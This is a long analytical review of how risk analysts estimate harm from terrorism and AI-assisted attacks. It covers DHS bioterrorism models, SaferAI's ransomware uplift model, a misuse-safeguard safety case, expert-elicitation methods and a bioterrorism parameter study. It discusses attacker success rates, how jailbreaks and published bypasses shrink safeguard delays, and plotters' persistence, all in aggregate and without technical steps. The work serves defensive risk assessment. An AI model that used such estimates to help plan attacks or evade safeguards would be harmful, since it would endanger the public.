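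In the main example, an attacker can carry out one of two attacks. Attack A has a 30% chance of success and Attack B has a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can protect heavily against one attack, which would reduce deaths from that attack to 100,000, or lightly against both, which would reduce deaths from either to 200,000. A conventional analyst would predict Attack B and recommend protecting heavily against it.

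Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether Attack B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, and the attacker then uses it. Otherwise the attacker falls back on Attack A, which still succeeds 30% of the time. Heavy protection against Attack B saves 540,000 lives on average, and light protection against both saves 576,000. The expected deaths that remain are:

| Expected deaths | Attacker can't investigate | Attacker can investigate B |
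|---|---|---|
| Protect heavily against B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Protect lightly against both | 120,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who wants the lowest average toll should protect against both only if the chance that the attacker can investigate is above 62.5%. When nobody can estimate that chance, Brown and Cox recommend the more cautious rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Here that means protecting against both, since its worst toll is 144,000 rather than 180,000.

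They also claim that the defender is safest when the attacker can investigate both attacks, because there is then a 28% chance that the attacker finds neither would work and gives up. This doesn't follow from their numbers. An attacker who investigates both launches only an attack that will work, and so succeeds 72% of the time before any new defence, compared with 60% for one who investigates neither.

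Past data can mislead a defender in a similar way. Brown and Cox invented a record of 2,111 attacks by elite and ordinary attackers:

| Success rate | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| Everyone | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Attack B is easier than Attack A for both groups. It looks harder in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the attempts at it. A defender who sees only that row would protect against Attack A. If the new protection pushed everyone towards Attack B and each group's success rate stayed the same, overall success would rise from 29% to 49%.

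Publishing a risk ranking can even change which attacks terrorists choose. If they avoid the top-ranked attacks because they assume the defender has prepared for them, the attacks ranked most likely will never happen. If they instead use the ranking to find the attack most likely to succeed, they will attempt whichever one the analysts put first, even if the analysts ordered the list at random.

Barry Ezell, a defender of the DHS approach, objected that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale, and that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox (2011) replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* that one counterexample disproves a general claim, and that analysts can't account for knowledge they don't have. Both replies are sound, but they don't fully answer Ezell. The examples prove that the formula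 can recommend the wrong defence, but they don't show how often it does, or that a more elaborate model would do better with the information governments actually have.

### Models with an attacker who chooses

The National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the review committee's report, proposes three alternatives. All three use the attacker's goals and options to calculate what the attacker will do.

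One is a decision tree. It looks like an event tree, but where the attacker has a choice, the analyst replaces the experts' probabilities with a rule that the attacker takes the branch with the highest expected damage. The analyst works backwards from the end of the tree, so each choice accounts for everything that could follow it. With two routes, this gives the fall from 10% to 8%.

The analyst now has to make assumptions about the attacker's aims and beliefs. If Route 2 would kill three times as many people as Route 1, an attacker who wanted to maximise deaths would prefer Route 2 from the start, and a defence on Route 1 would achieve nothing. If the new defence on Route 1 is secret, attackers keep using that route and succeed 1% of the time, but if it is visible, they switch to Route 2 and succeed 8% of the time.

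DHS's best argument against the committee was that a decision tree of this kind assumes terrorists know which choices will do the most damage, when the government's own models can't always predict that. A realistic version would use the damage that terrorists *expect* to cause, but DHS said such data don't exist. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an advocacy group, criticised DHS for concentrating on high-consequence scenarios with little regard to what is known about adversaries' intent and capability. Modelling an attacker who always finds the most damaging option would push the assessment further towards those scenarios.

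The committee's second proposal adds the defender's choices, in three moves. The defender invests in visible defences, the attacker sees them and picks an attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is in place. In symbols, where d is the defence, a the attack and m the response to it:

min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − damage avoided(d, a, m)]

The defender picks the d that makes the worst attack least harmful. In the two-route example, that is the 4.5% column. The model requires a damage figure for every pairing of defence and attack, an estimate of what each response would save, and the budgets and technical limits of both sides. The committee called it very conservative, because the defender prepares for the worst attack within the enemy's means. If terrorists want something other than maximum damage, the damage will be lower than the model predicts.

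The committee's third proposal uses game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. It runs a Monte Carlo simulation on the damage figures, solves the game for each draw, and counts how often each choice is best. Suppose the estimates for Routes 1 and 2 have independent, bell-shaped errors, each with a standard deviation of two percentage points. Route 2 is then better for the attacker in about 24% of the draws, although its average is lower. A model that used only the averages would predict that every attacker takes Route 1, which would give the defender no reason to watch Route 2.

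A modeller can also assume that only some attackers react. If half the attackers always split 60/40 between the routes and the other half take the better route, the defence on Route 1 lowers overall success from 9.6% to 5.9%. Someone then has to estimate the share who react, but there have been too few attacks to base an estimate on.

DHS adopted part of this advice. Its 2008 edition came too late for the committee to review, but Parnell and colleagues wrote that its changes would not alter the committee's verdict. The next complete edition after 2010 appeared in May 2017. According to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, this edition introduced models of an intelligent adversary who chooses the best strategy, and recorded whether each expert's input rested on official reporting or on opinion. DHS officials said they had acted on 12 of the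 committee's 13 recommendations, but GAO did not check whether the changes addressed the criticisms.

DHS declined the recommendation to ask experts for single probabilities instead of ranges. The committee had pointed out that ranges don't affect the average result. For example, an estimate split equally between 10% and 30% gives the same expected deaths as an estimate of 20%. DHS kept the ranges because they show leaders how uncertain the ranking is, which seems reasonable for an assessment that relies so heavily on judgement. The 2017 edition also grew to more than 5 billion scenarios, although the committee had asked for less detail.

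The assessments' effect on policy is unclear. GAO's *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) found that DHS had used its risk assessments directly in only 2 of 12 response plans for such attacks.

### A small route graph

A route graph maps the ways to reach a goal, with points for the steps and arrows between them. Unlike a single chain, it can show that blocking one step leaves another route open. *ABT-SIM* (Nowak and Skowronek, 2026), a web prototype built at a hackathon in April 2026, lets users draw such graphs for biological attacks. Users give each step a probability and switch safeguards on and off to see how the overall result changes. A chart ranks the safeguards by how much each reduces the risk.

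The graph joins routes with logic gates. An AND gate requires every step that leads into it, while an OR gate requires only one. The usual formula for independent alternatives gives an OR gate joining Routes 1 and 2 a probability of 1 − (0.9 × 0.92) = 17.2%, which falls to 8.9% when a defence cuts Route 1 to 1%. These figures assume that the attacker tries both routes. An attacker who can make only one attempt has at most a 10% chance of success before the defence and 8% after it. Anyone who uses an OR gate therefore needs to decide how many attempts an attacker gets.

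Nowak and Skowronek present their tool as a way to explore how adversaries route around controls, but the prototype calculates probabilities on a fixed graph and does not model an attacker who compares routes and picks one. A user who wants attackers to switch routes when a safeguard is turned on has to change the numbers by hand. The developers did not validate the tool, either by comparing its results with known threat pathways or by testing it with biosecurity professionals, and they warn that its assumptions about how steps depend on one another may be wrong.

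## From AI test results and safeguards to estimated harm

AI companies score what their models can do, for example by the share of hacking puzzles a model solves. A risk model needs estimates of how many people attack, how often they succeed and how much damage they do. No known formula converts test scores into these estimates. Righetti relied on judgement when he assumed that an AI system that gave science graduates a ten-point gain would also double the success of PhDs. Other researchers have tried to link scores to harm using methods that outsiders can inspect and repeat.

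Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper that scores for separate skills also don't show how the skills combine. Suppose an attack has two steps, each with a 10% chance of success. An AI model that makes only one step certain raises the overall chance of success from 1% to 10%, but a model that makes both certain raises it to 100%. A company that tests each skill on its own could therefore miss most of the added risk.

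### SaferAI's six steps

The methodology paper comes from SaferAI, a French non-profit. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine kinds of cyberattack, from an amateur who redirects invoices to a state that steals aircraft designs. It has six steps:

1. Choose scenarios, each with a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack.
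2. Model each scenario with four factors: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate the baseline, with little or no help from AI.
4. Choose indicators of AI capability, such as test scores.
5. Ask experts what value each factor would take at each level of the indicator.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

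### A ransomware scenario

In the scenario SaferAI describes most fully, criminal groups of about ten people break into companies with 75 to 250 employees. They copy each company's data, encrypt the originals and demand a ransom, hoping for about $100,000 on average.

To estimate the number of groups, Murray and colleagues start with 700 "affiliates", the criminals who carry out attacks with ransomware supplied by others. They assume that 200 of these are ten-person groups and that 40% of those attack companies of the right size, which leaves 80. They assume that 40% of these both copy and encrypt data, which leaves 32. According to a survey by the security company Sophos, about 29% of attacks begin through a software flaw, as this scenario requires, so the final estimate is about 10 groups, with a 90% interval of 1 to 40.

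Three calculations informed the estimate of how many attacks a group would attempt each year. The time an attack takes would limit a group to about 150 attempts. Records of successful attacks suggested 350, and a group that wanted one paid ransom a month would need 400. The final estimate was 200, with an interval of 75 to 500.

The figure of 350 is shaky. It assumes that each person carries out three or four successful attacks a year and that one attempt in ten succeeds. Some of the evidence comes from one gang, LockBit, whose 190 affiliates had about 2,500 victims over four years, or about three a year per affiliate. But Murray and colleagues elsewhere define an affiliate as a whole group, not one person. On that definition, the same calculation gives about 33 attempts per group.

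Nine steps in the attack can fail, and their most likely chances of success multiply to:

0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.85 × 0.65 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 = 6.4%

Ten groups that each make 200 attempts a year would therefore succeed about 128 times in total. About 30% of victims pay, so the groups would collect about 38 ransoms. If each successful attack cost its victim $1 million (an invented figure), the baseline loss would be $128 million a year.

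The average would be higher than 2,000 attempts a year, because the ranges extend further above the most likely values than below them. For factors such as the number of groups, the simulation uses a curve whose average is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6. If the curve ran from 1 to 40, the average number of groups would be 13.5. The same formula gives an average of 229 attempts per group, so the average total would be about 3,100 attempts a year.

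### From a test score to a loss

SaferAI used two benchmarks, or fixed sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software flaws from programmes that pay people to find them. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and picked five from each benchmark. For each of the five, experts estimated what a factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve that task and every easier one. With ten factors, each expert made 50 estimates.

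A Bayesian network, a diagram of quantities joined by arrows, connects these answers. The probabilities for each quantity depend on the quantities that point to it. Here the benchmark results point to the four factors, which together determine the loss. In October 2025, the best results SaferAI used were 55% on Cybench and 12.5% on BountyBench. SaferAI converted each percentage into the hardest task that a model with that score should be able to solve. The network then replaced the baseline values with the experts' values for that task. The conversion is approximate because AI models sometimes solve a hard task and fail an easier one.

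Suppose the experts' answers raised the number of groups from 10 to 15, the chance of the first step from 60% to 75% and the chance of the second from 50% to 60%. (These changes are invented.) Successful attacks would rise from 128 to 288 a year, and losses from $128 million to $288 million. The extra groups multiply the risk by 1.5, and so do the better chances of success (1.25 × 1.2). Murray and colleagues attribute an increase to its causes in proportion to the logarithms of their multipliers, so the extra groups and the better chances would each account for half.

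The experts estimated the chance of passing each step, assuming the attacker had passed the previous one. These estimates give the right overall chance of success only if nobody can pass a step without having passed all the earlier ones.

In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's ranges. This matters when some experts consistently give higher estimates than others. If one expert thinks AI doubles all four factors and another thinks it changes none, each run multiplies the risk by either 16 or 1, for an average of 8.5. Picking an expert separately for each factor would give an average of only about 5, because most runs would mix the two experts' estimates.

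Nine human experts assessed the ransomware scenario. In more than three quarters of the simulation runs based on their estimates, the increase in risk was below the average. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to play five imaginary experts. The model also assessed the ransomware scenario, where the human experts' estimated increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times as large as the model's.

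According to the results, AI as of October 2025 raised the risk in seven of the nine scenarios and lowered it in espionage and in ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of the decrease comes from the method, because the AI model often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had. For example, if it kept 10 as the most likely number of groups but narrowed the range from 1–40 to 5–15, the average would drop from 13.5 to 10, and the estimated risk would fall by about a quarter even though the best guess had not changed.

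The benchmark scores are measurements, and incident data support parts of the baseline. Murray and colleagues found no objective data linking a benchmark score to a change in real attacks, so that link rests on judgement. They call their results illustrative and advise against using the exact numbers for decisions.

### Safeguards that cost attackers time

SaferAI's scenarios assume that attackers have full use of the AI model. Murray and colleagues suggest that a later version could multiply the risk by the chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards. Joshua Clymer and colleagues took a different approach in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), published with the UK government's AI Security Institute. They wrote an example safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

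The example concerns a hypothetical developer of an AI assistant that could help people cause serious harm. The developer has testers try to get past the safeguards and records how much effort this takes. It enters the result in an "uplift model", along with estimates of how many people attempt the harm, how long they persist and how their chance of success grows with effort. The model, which has its own website, then estimates how much misuse the safeguards deter.

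In a small example with invented numbers, 100 people make an attempt each year. Eighty will spend one month on it and twenty will spend three. Each month of work adds 2 percentage points to a person's chance of success without the AI assistant and 10 points with it. Getting past the assistant's safeguards uses up some of that time, and each person works with or without the assistant, depending on which gives the better chance of success.

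| Time needed to get past the safeguards | Successes per year | Successes added by AI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14 | 11.2 |
| Half a month | 9 | 6.2 |
| One month | 5.6 | 2.8 |
| Two months | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Three months | 2.8 | 0 |

As the delay grows, the number of successes falls steeply at first and then levels off at the baseline of 2.8. A one-month delay removes three quarters of the successes that AI adds. The remaining quarter comes entirely from the twenty patient people, which a single multiplier for access would not show.

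The developer can measure the delay, although its testers may be more or less skilled than real attackers. The attackers' patience is a matter of judgement, and it affects how much harm a given delay prevents. If fifty people were patient instead of twenty, the same one-month delay would remove only 56% of the added successes.

The delay can also disappear suddenly if somebody publishes a way to bypass the safeguards. In the table, reducing the delay from two months to zero multiplies the added successes by 14. The hypothetical developer therefore keeps testing after release and updates its estimate of the risk.

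### Putting a price on imagined catastrophes

SaferAI and Clymer both begin with a known type of attack. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) are more concerned with catastrophes nobody has thought of yet. They propose that one team write detailed scenarios and that a separate group of insurance underwriters, who price risks for insurers, estimate how often each would happen and what it would cost. An agency would combine the estimates, publish them with the scenario and repeat the process with a new scenario.

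They describe the losses with a compound Poisson process, a standard model in insurance:

X(t) = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N(t)

X(t) is the total loss up to time t, and N(t) is the number of catastrophes by then. Catastrophes occur at random at an average rate of λ per year, and the chance of another doesn't depend on how long ago the last one happened. Each Z is the loss from one catastrophe, drawn independently from the same distribution with mean ξ. The expected loss is λ × ξ per year.

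Suppose the underwriters price two invented scenarios. The first would happen once in 50 years on average and cost $20 billion, and the second once in 200 years and cost $200 billion. Their expected losses are $0.4 billion and $1 billion a year, for a total of $1.4 billion. As with the toy hazard, most years would bring no loss, and there is a 78% chance that neither catastrophe happens in a given decade.

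Carpenter and colleagues also calculate what an analyst would miss by not speculating. If the analyst would have noticed a share π of the imagined risk anyway, the estimate is too low by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. With π at 30%, that is about $1 billion a year in the example. But the formula treats the underwriters' figures as correct. Although Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the estimated losses, they assume these average out to zero. If underwriters consistently exaggerate, speculation could make the total less accurate.

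They model the procedure on the US Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, which has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary radioactive car bomb in Atlanta. The request specifies the street corner, the time and the wind. Insurers can use these details because they know which nearby buildings and workers they cover. They don't have to estimate how likely the attack is.

Details make a scenario's likelihood harder to estimate. The chance of that exact attack at that corner is practically zero, so underwriters would have to price a class of similar attacks and decide how wide the class is. If two scenarios belong to overlapping classes, adding their expected losses counts some attacks twice. Carpenter and colleagues recognise that the classes must not overlap but leave open which details matter for the estimate. Insurers' records can support the loss figures for an imagined attack,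 but underwriters have to estimate its frequency by judgement alone.

### Comparing an estimate with a threshold

Whether the two priced scenarios cross a threshold depends on what the threshold measures. Their expected loss of $1.4 billion a year would exceed an annual limit of $1 billion. Their chance of causing more than $100 billion of damage at once is about 0.5% a year, which would exceed a limit of one in a thousand but not one in a hundred.

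The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Severe economic harm therefore begins at roughly $100 billion. But the framework doesn't set an acceptable probability for such harm, so a quantitative model's expected loss can't be compared directly with that figure. OpenAI bases its decisions on capabilities instead. An AI model reaches the "High" level for cyberattacks if, for example, it can automate complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets.

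In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) try to translate such company rules into a common unit, expected harm. For each type of attack, they subtract the baseline from the expected harm with AI, then multiply the result by a factor for how the company releases the model, with public access set to 1.

The cyber calculation starts from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year. It also uses results from a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed in 6 of 10 trials. Public access to a model this capable would add an estimated $67.9 billion of harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, a comparison figure taken from the California law SB 53, a company would have to cut attackers' effective access to about 1.5% of what public release gives them.

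The number of completed trials was measured, but Anterola and colleagues chose provisional values for most of the other inputs, including the number of attempts of each type and the effect of restricting access. They also use the completion rate as the chance of success for one class of attackers, much as Walsh used marks out of ten. The $500 billion figure comes from earlier research, with a 90% interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The estimate of added harm is proportional to this figure, so it ranges from about $14 billion to $136 billion across that interval if the other inputs stay the same.

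The $1 billion comparison is also rough, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. The amount in the law applies to a single incident, while 73% of their total comes from huge numbers of small crimes such as phishing. Their total also leaves out AI's help to defenders. If that help cancelled all the added harm from those small crimes, about $18 billion would remain.

Under the proposed minimum threshold, which isn't derived from the dollar figures, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its AI model could complete the whole simulated attack at a rate distinguishable from zero, with a fixed computing budget. To prevent one lucky trial from triggering this requirement, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval to be above zero. But with the chosen type of interval (Clopper–Pearson), the lower end is above zero after any success. One success in ten trials gives a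 lower end of about 0.25%, so a single lucky trial would still trigger the requirement.

The proposed shared threshold would have made a difference in April 2026, when two models would have crossed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed the simulated attack in 2 of 10 trials, and the company classified it as High and added safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview did better, but Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold.

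The same paper's comparison of benchmarks also shows how quickly a link between scores and risk can go out of date. Anterola and colleagues rejected Cybench because the best models already solved about 93% of it. SaferAI's estimates only go up to a model that can solve every Cybench task, so progress beyond that point would not change the factors that depend on Cybench.

For biological attacks, Anterola and colleagues propose no threshold that a company could apply today, partly because there are too few past attacks to check an estimate against. Existing tests mostly measure knowledge and planning, and an AI that scores well on them may add little risk while the practical work remains difficult. The rule they would want applies if, in at least one simulation run in ten, AI raised an attacker's chance of success by more than a set factor, such as two, and if the increase came mainly from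 the practical stages. No one has yet published the stage-by-stage estimates that such a simulation would need.

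## Where the parameter values come from

A modeller can take a parameter value from five kinds of source, listed here roughly from strongest to weakest: direct counts, reference classes (records of comparable events), case studies, structured expert judgement and plain assumption. Righetti uses all five in his model of bioterrorism and grades the public evidence for each parameter.

| Parameter | Main sources | Grade |
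|---|---|---|
| A: people | Education and wealth statistics | High |
| Perseverance (used to estimate L) | Terrorism cases, a survey | Medium |
| L: laboratory success | Earlier expert estimates, a survey, error rates in other work | Low |
| O: operational success | Records of plots, a survey | Medium |
| R: radicalisation | Records of plots, rates of other violence, a survey | Low |
| E: escalation | Private conversations with experts | Low |
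| D: deaths | Death tolls of natural epidemics | High |

### Counting people

American universities award about 435,000 bachelor's degrees in science and engineering a year. Righetti turns that count into a worldwide number of graduates who could afford the equipment:

435,000 × 25 × 0.6 × 3.5 ≈ 23 million, which he rounds to 20 million

The 25 is the effective number of graduating years. People aged 20 to 64 span 45 graduating years, but fewer people took these degrees in the 1980s, which reduces the effective number to 28. Degree statistics support this reduction. He subtracts another three because skills go out of date, based on his own guess that graduates lose between 0.1% and 2% of their relevant skill each year.

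The 0.6 is the share with enough savings. He estimates it from surveys of household wealth, adjusting upwards because graduates are richer than average and downwards because terrorists tend to be young. He gives the terrorists' ages only about half weight, partly because the suspect in the 2001 anthrax letters was 55.

The factor of 3.5 scales the American figure up to the world, and its value depends on the proxy used. America's share of the world's population would give a factor of 25, its share of science graduates 11, its share of world output 6.6 and its share of virology doctorates 3. The proxies that give the largest factors include many people who could not afford the equipment, so he chose a factor near the bottom of the range. Using 6.6 would have nearly doubled the answer.

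The same method gives about 87,000 people with a relevant PhD. He uses 150,000 instead, after comparing his figures with private estimates from a biosecurity consultancy, but omits the details of that comparison from the published report. So even a parameter graded "high" includes a step that outsiders can't check.

### Choosing comparable events

There is no direct data on operational success, so Righetti looks for similar events. One database lists 581 terrorist attempts to obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.

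| Attempts included | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 263 of 581 | 45% |
| By individuals | 21 of 82 | 26% |
| Involving biological agents | 26 of 130 | 20% |
| By individuals, involving biological agents | 10 of 48 | 21% |

The last row is the closest match to a lone attacker, but it is also the smallest sample. Given sampling error alone, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 34%. The database probably also misses many failures, because successes are easier to notice. Less similar events give a much wider range. Two of 32 plots against American presidents since the Second World War injured their target (6%), while 18 of 23 sophisticated heists succeeded (78%). Righetti uses these two rates as rough lower and upper bounds.

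Reference classes are even weaker for estimating laboratory success. Righetti takes error rates from other kinds of work and applies them to every step of a long procedure. A 2% error rate for routine tasks, applied to 100 actions, gives a trained person a 13% chance of finishing without a mistake. A 3% rate from surgery, applied to 14 sections, gives 65%, and the accident rate of glider pilots, applied to 1,000 small movements, gives 97%. The number of steps matters as much as the error rate. With 50 routine actions instead of 100, the chance would rise from 13% to 36%. Righetti calls these comparisons a "sanity check", but they can't rule out much because their results range from 13% to 97%.

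He had two other estimates of the chance that a PhD would succeed in the laboratory. The 12 experts Rose and colleagues asked in 2024 put it at 55% to 75% for highly skilled people, and the Forecasting Research Institute's survey implied about 11%. He chose 20%.

There is plenty of data on deaths from natural epidemics, but the average depends on a few extreme events. Most of the sources compared imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers the average to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million. Data on ordinary epidemics cannot establish whether a deliberate release could kill more than 100 million people.

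### How long plotters persist

For Righetti, the researcher Rose Hadshar reviewed 13 past plots involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and judged how long each had lasted. Six lasted at least three months, three at least a year and one at least two years.

These cases have two opposite biases. Many plots ended in arrest, and the plotters might otherwise have continued for longer. But someone who loses interest after a month seldom appears in any record, so the known cases probably overstate how persistent plotters are.

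Righetti also used the survey, and compared its results with the rates at which people give up diets, New Year's resolutions and going to the gym. Most of the sources fit a rule that the number of people still trying halves each time the duration doubles. If everyone tries for at least one month, about a third reach three months, 16% reach six and 8% reach a year. His 90% interval for the share who remain after each doubling is 35% to 70%, so between about 2% and 28% could last a year.

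He acknowledges that data on dieters is weak evidence about terrorists, and the survey figures are inconsistent. His main text cites a survey estimate that about 35% of plotters would last three months, but his appendix gives medians of 50% for both experts and superforecasters.

The halving rule then feeds into laboratory success. The median survey respondent gave science graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months of work, 3.5% after six and 7% after a year. Ignoring anyone who stops before three months:

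- 16% stop between three and six months: 16% × 0.8% = 0.13%
- 8% stop between six months and a year: 8% × 3.5% = 0.28%
- 8% last a year or more: 8% × 7% = 0.56%

The total is about 1%, the value in his model. More than half of it comes from the 8% who last a year, the group with the fewest supporting cases.

### Radicalisation, where there is almost no data

Nobody publishes a count of people who set out to cause an epidemic, so Righetti compares rates of related events, in attempts per million people per year. Records of people who pursued biological agents suggest a rate of about 0.01 for science graduates. He also assumes that attempts to cause an epidemic are about as common as plots to assassinate an American president, a rate he puts at 0.1.

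The second figure appears to be a mistake. In his appendix, he counts 32 plots since the war in an average population of 175 million American adults, or one plot per 400 million person-years (0.0025 per million). His main text gives 32 plots per 400 million person-years, which is 32 times that rate.

Righetti's rate of 0.03 lies halfway between 0.01 and 0.1 on a logarithmic scale. With the corrected figure, the halfway point would be 0.005, six times lower. He doesn't say that he averaged the two figures, so the effect on his estimate is uncertain, but if the rates for all three groups were six times lower, every risk figure in the model would also be six times lower. The error might also explain part of the thirtyfold gap between the rate in his tables and the one in his appendix.

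There is also good reason to think the true rate could be higher. The public record contains about eight American incidents this century involving the poison ricin, or roughly 0.3 a year. Some of the experts Righetti interviewed felt sure that more than ten people a year intend to use it. Governments may hold better data on foiled or abandoned plots, and Righetti suggests they could reduce this uncertainty more easily than outside researchers.

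The 20% figure for escalation is even harder to check. Righetti found no public estimate, relied heavily on private conversations, and withheld the details because they could help an attacker.

### Asking experts in four steps

When records don't cover a parameter, modellers ask experts to estimate it. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate), a variant of the Delphi method in which experts answer, see one another's answers and then answer again.

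Suppose three experts estimate the yearly chance of some event.

1. **Investigate.** Each expert studies the evidence and answers alone, so that nobody simply follows the most senior person. They answer 0.01%, 0.1% and 10%.
2. **Discuss.** The organiser shows the group all three answers, usually without names, and the experts compare their reasons. They don't have to agree. The third expert realises that she gave the chance per century.
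3. **Estimate.** Each expert answers again in private. A 10% chance per century is about 0.1% a year, so the answers are now 0.01%, 0.1% and 0.1%.
4. **Aggregate.** The organiser combines the second answers with a formula.

Murray and colleagues ask experts for a most likely value and a range for each parameter, so that the simulation can include each expert's uncertainty.

If the third expert had really meant 10% a year, the choice of formula would decide the headline:

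| Method | Result | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean: add the answers and divide by three | 3.4% | 30 years |
| Geometric mean: multiply the answers and take the cube root | 0.22% | 460 years |
| Median: take the middle answer | 0.1% | 1,000 years |

The highest answer almost entirely determines the arithmetic mean. Lowering the first answer from 0.01% to 0.0001% would leave the arithmetic mean at 3.4%, but the geometric mean would fall to 0.05%. A single answer of zero would make the geometric mean zero, whatever the other two experts answered. The median leaves out both extremes, even if one of them is right.

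The arithmetic mean is correct for someone who thinks each expert is equally likely to be right, because a one-in-three chance that the risk is 10% alone contributes 3.3 percentage points. The median makes more sense if extreme answers are probably misunderstandings. After the correction in step 3, the three methods give 0.07%, 0.05% and 0.1%, so half an hour of discussion would change the estimate far more than the choice of formula would.

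Medians can also hide disagreement when they are used to combine ranges. Suppose each of the original three experts gives a range from a third of their best guess to three times it. The median low end is 0.03% and the median high end is 0.3%, so the combined range excludes the best guesses of two of the three experts. Righetti combines his reviewers' ranges in this way.

### The 2025 survey

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the largest survey of this kind, with 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters. It asked them to estimate the risk in 2028 of a human-caused epidemic (from an attack or a laboratory accident) that kills more than 100,000 people. The participants then forecast the risk again for each of 13 hypothetical AI capabilities, assuming that tests in early 2026 had revealed it, and for some safeguards.

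| Imagined condition | Median expert's yearly risk |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches the best of five teams of virologists on a troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make an influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

In the package of safeguards, AI companies keep their most advanced models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private and protect the models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's restrictions). Major economies also require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Together these measures remove about 90% of the added risk. The superforecasters gave similar answers about the effect of AI.

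The first rise, from 0.3% to 1.5%, is not purely an estimate of uplift. If AI passed the virology test by early 2026, it would probably also be advancing quickly in general, and a forecaster might raise the risk for that reason too. The figures also imply that the participants thought a pass by then was unlikely. A forecaster who puts the overall risk at 0.3% and the risk given a pass at 1.5% can give a pass at most a 20% chance, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%.

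It is also odd that the median risk was slightly higher for AI that scores well on a test than for AI that enables half of non-experts to do the real laboratory work. The difference is small and may be noise, but it suggests the medians are too rough to rank the capabilities.

The black lines in the charts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* are 95% confidence intervals for the median. They show how far the median might move if the institute had recruited a different group of similar people, so a short line doesn't mean the experts agreed. With 46 answers, the usual method draws the line from the 16th-lowest answer to the 31st, so up to 30 of the answers could be outside it.

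The answers to narrower questions varied widely. The survey asked what share of biology PhDs would spend at least a month in 2026 trying to create an epidemic weapon. Righetti reports a typical answer of 1 in 100,000, with a range from 1 in 30,000 to 1 in 30 million. Two people said 1 in 1,000, which would mean 150 plotters a year among his 150,000 PhDs. The answers formed two clusters on whether a design capable of causing an epidemic already exists. Some of the participants who were surest that one does had misunderstood the question and cited past strains, such as COVID-19, that would not necessarily cause a pandemic today.

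The survey's narrow answers also conflict with its headline estimate of 0.3%. If 1 in 100,000 PhDs made an attempt each year, Righetti's other baseline values would give about a 4% yearly chance of an epidemic from PhDs alone. His threshold is 10,000 deaths and the survey's is 100,000, but that difference seems unlikely to account for the whole gap. He treated the survey's radicalisation figures as an upper bound and used a rate more than thirty times lower.

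### Eleven reviewers

The survey's participants did not see Righetti's estimates. He recruited a second, smaller group of six experts and five superforecasters to criticise the estimates in March and April 2025. He chose the experts by convenience but looked for people who had published different views. The Forecasting Research Institute recommended the superforecasters because they had given high-quality answers in its survey, and Righetti didn't know their opinions beforehand. Experts received $1,000 and superforecasters $400 for about five hours' work.

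The reviewers read a draft of Righetti's reasoning and gave a low and a high value for each parameter. They saw the result the model produced from their values, and could enter a different final answer if they disagreed with it. Righetti circulated a summary of everyone's answers and reasons, pointed out clear errors and let the reviewers revise. The process is close to IDEA, except that the reviewers saw someone else's answer before giving their own.

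| Median, today → with AI | Righetti | All eleven | Six experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% → 1.05% | 0.1% → 0.6% | 0.2% → 0.6% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 → 14,000 | 2,000 → 8,000 | 5,000 → 7,000 |

Righetti says that the reviewers' figures mostly match his own, though some are somewhat lower. That is true of the baseline, but the estimates of AI's effect differ more. AI raises the reviewers' median by 6,000 deaths a year, compared with 12,000 in his estimate. At his value per life, their median implies about $50 billion a year in added damage, half of what his estimate implies. The median reviewer also thought that AI would make 350,000 people capable of an attack, about a third of his figure.

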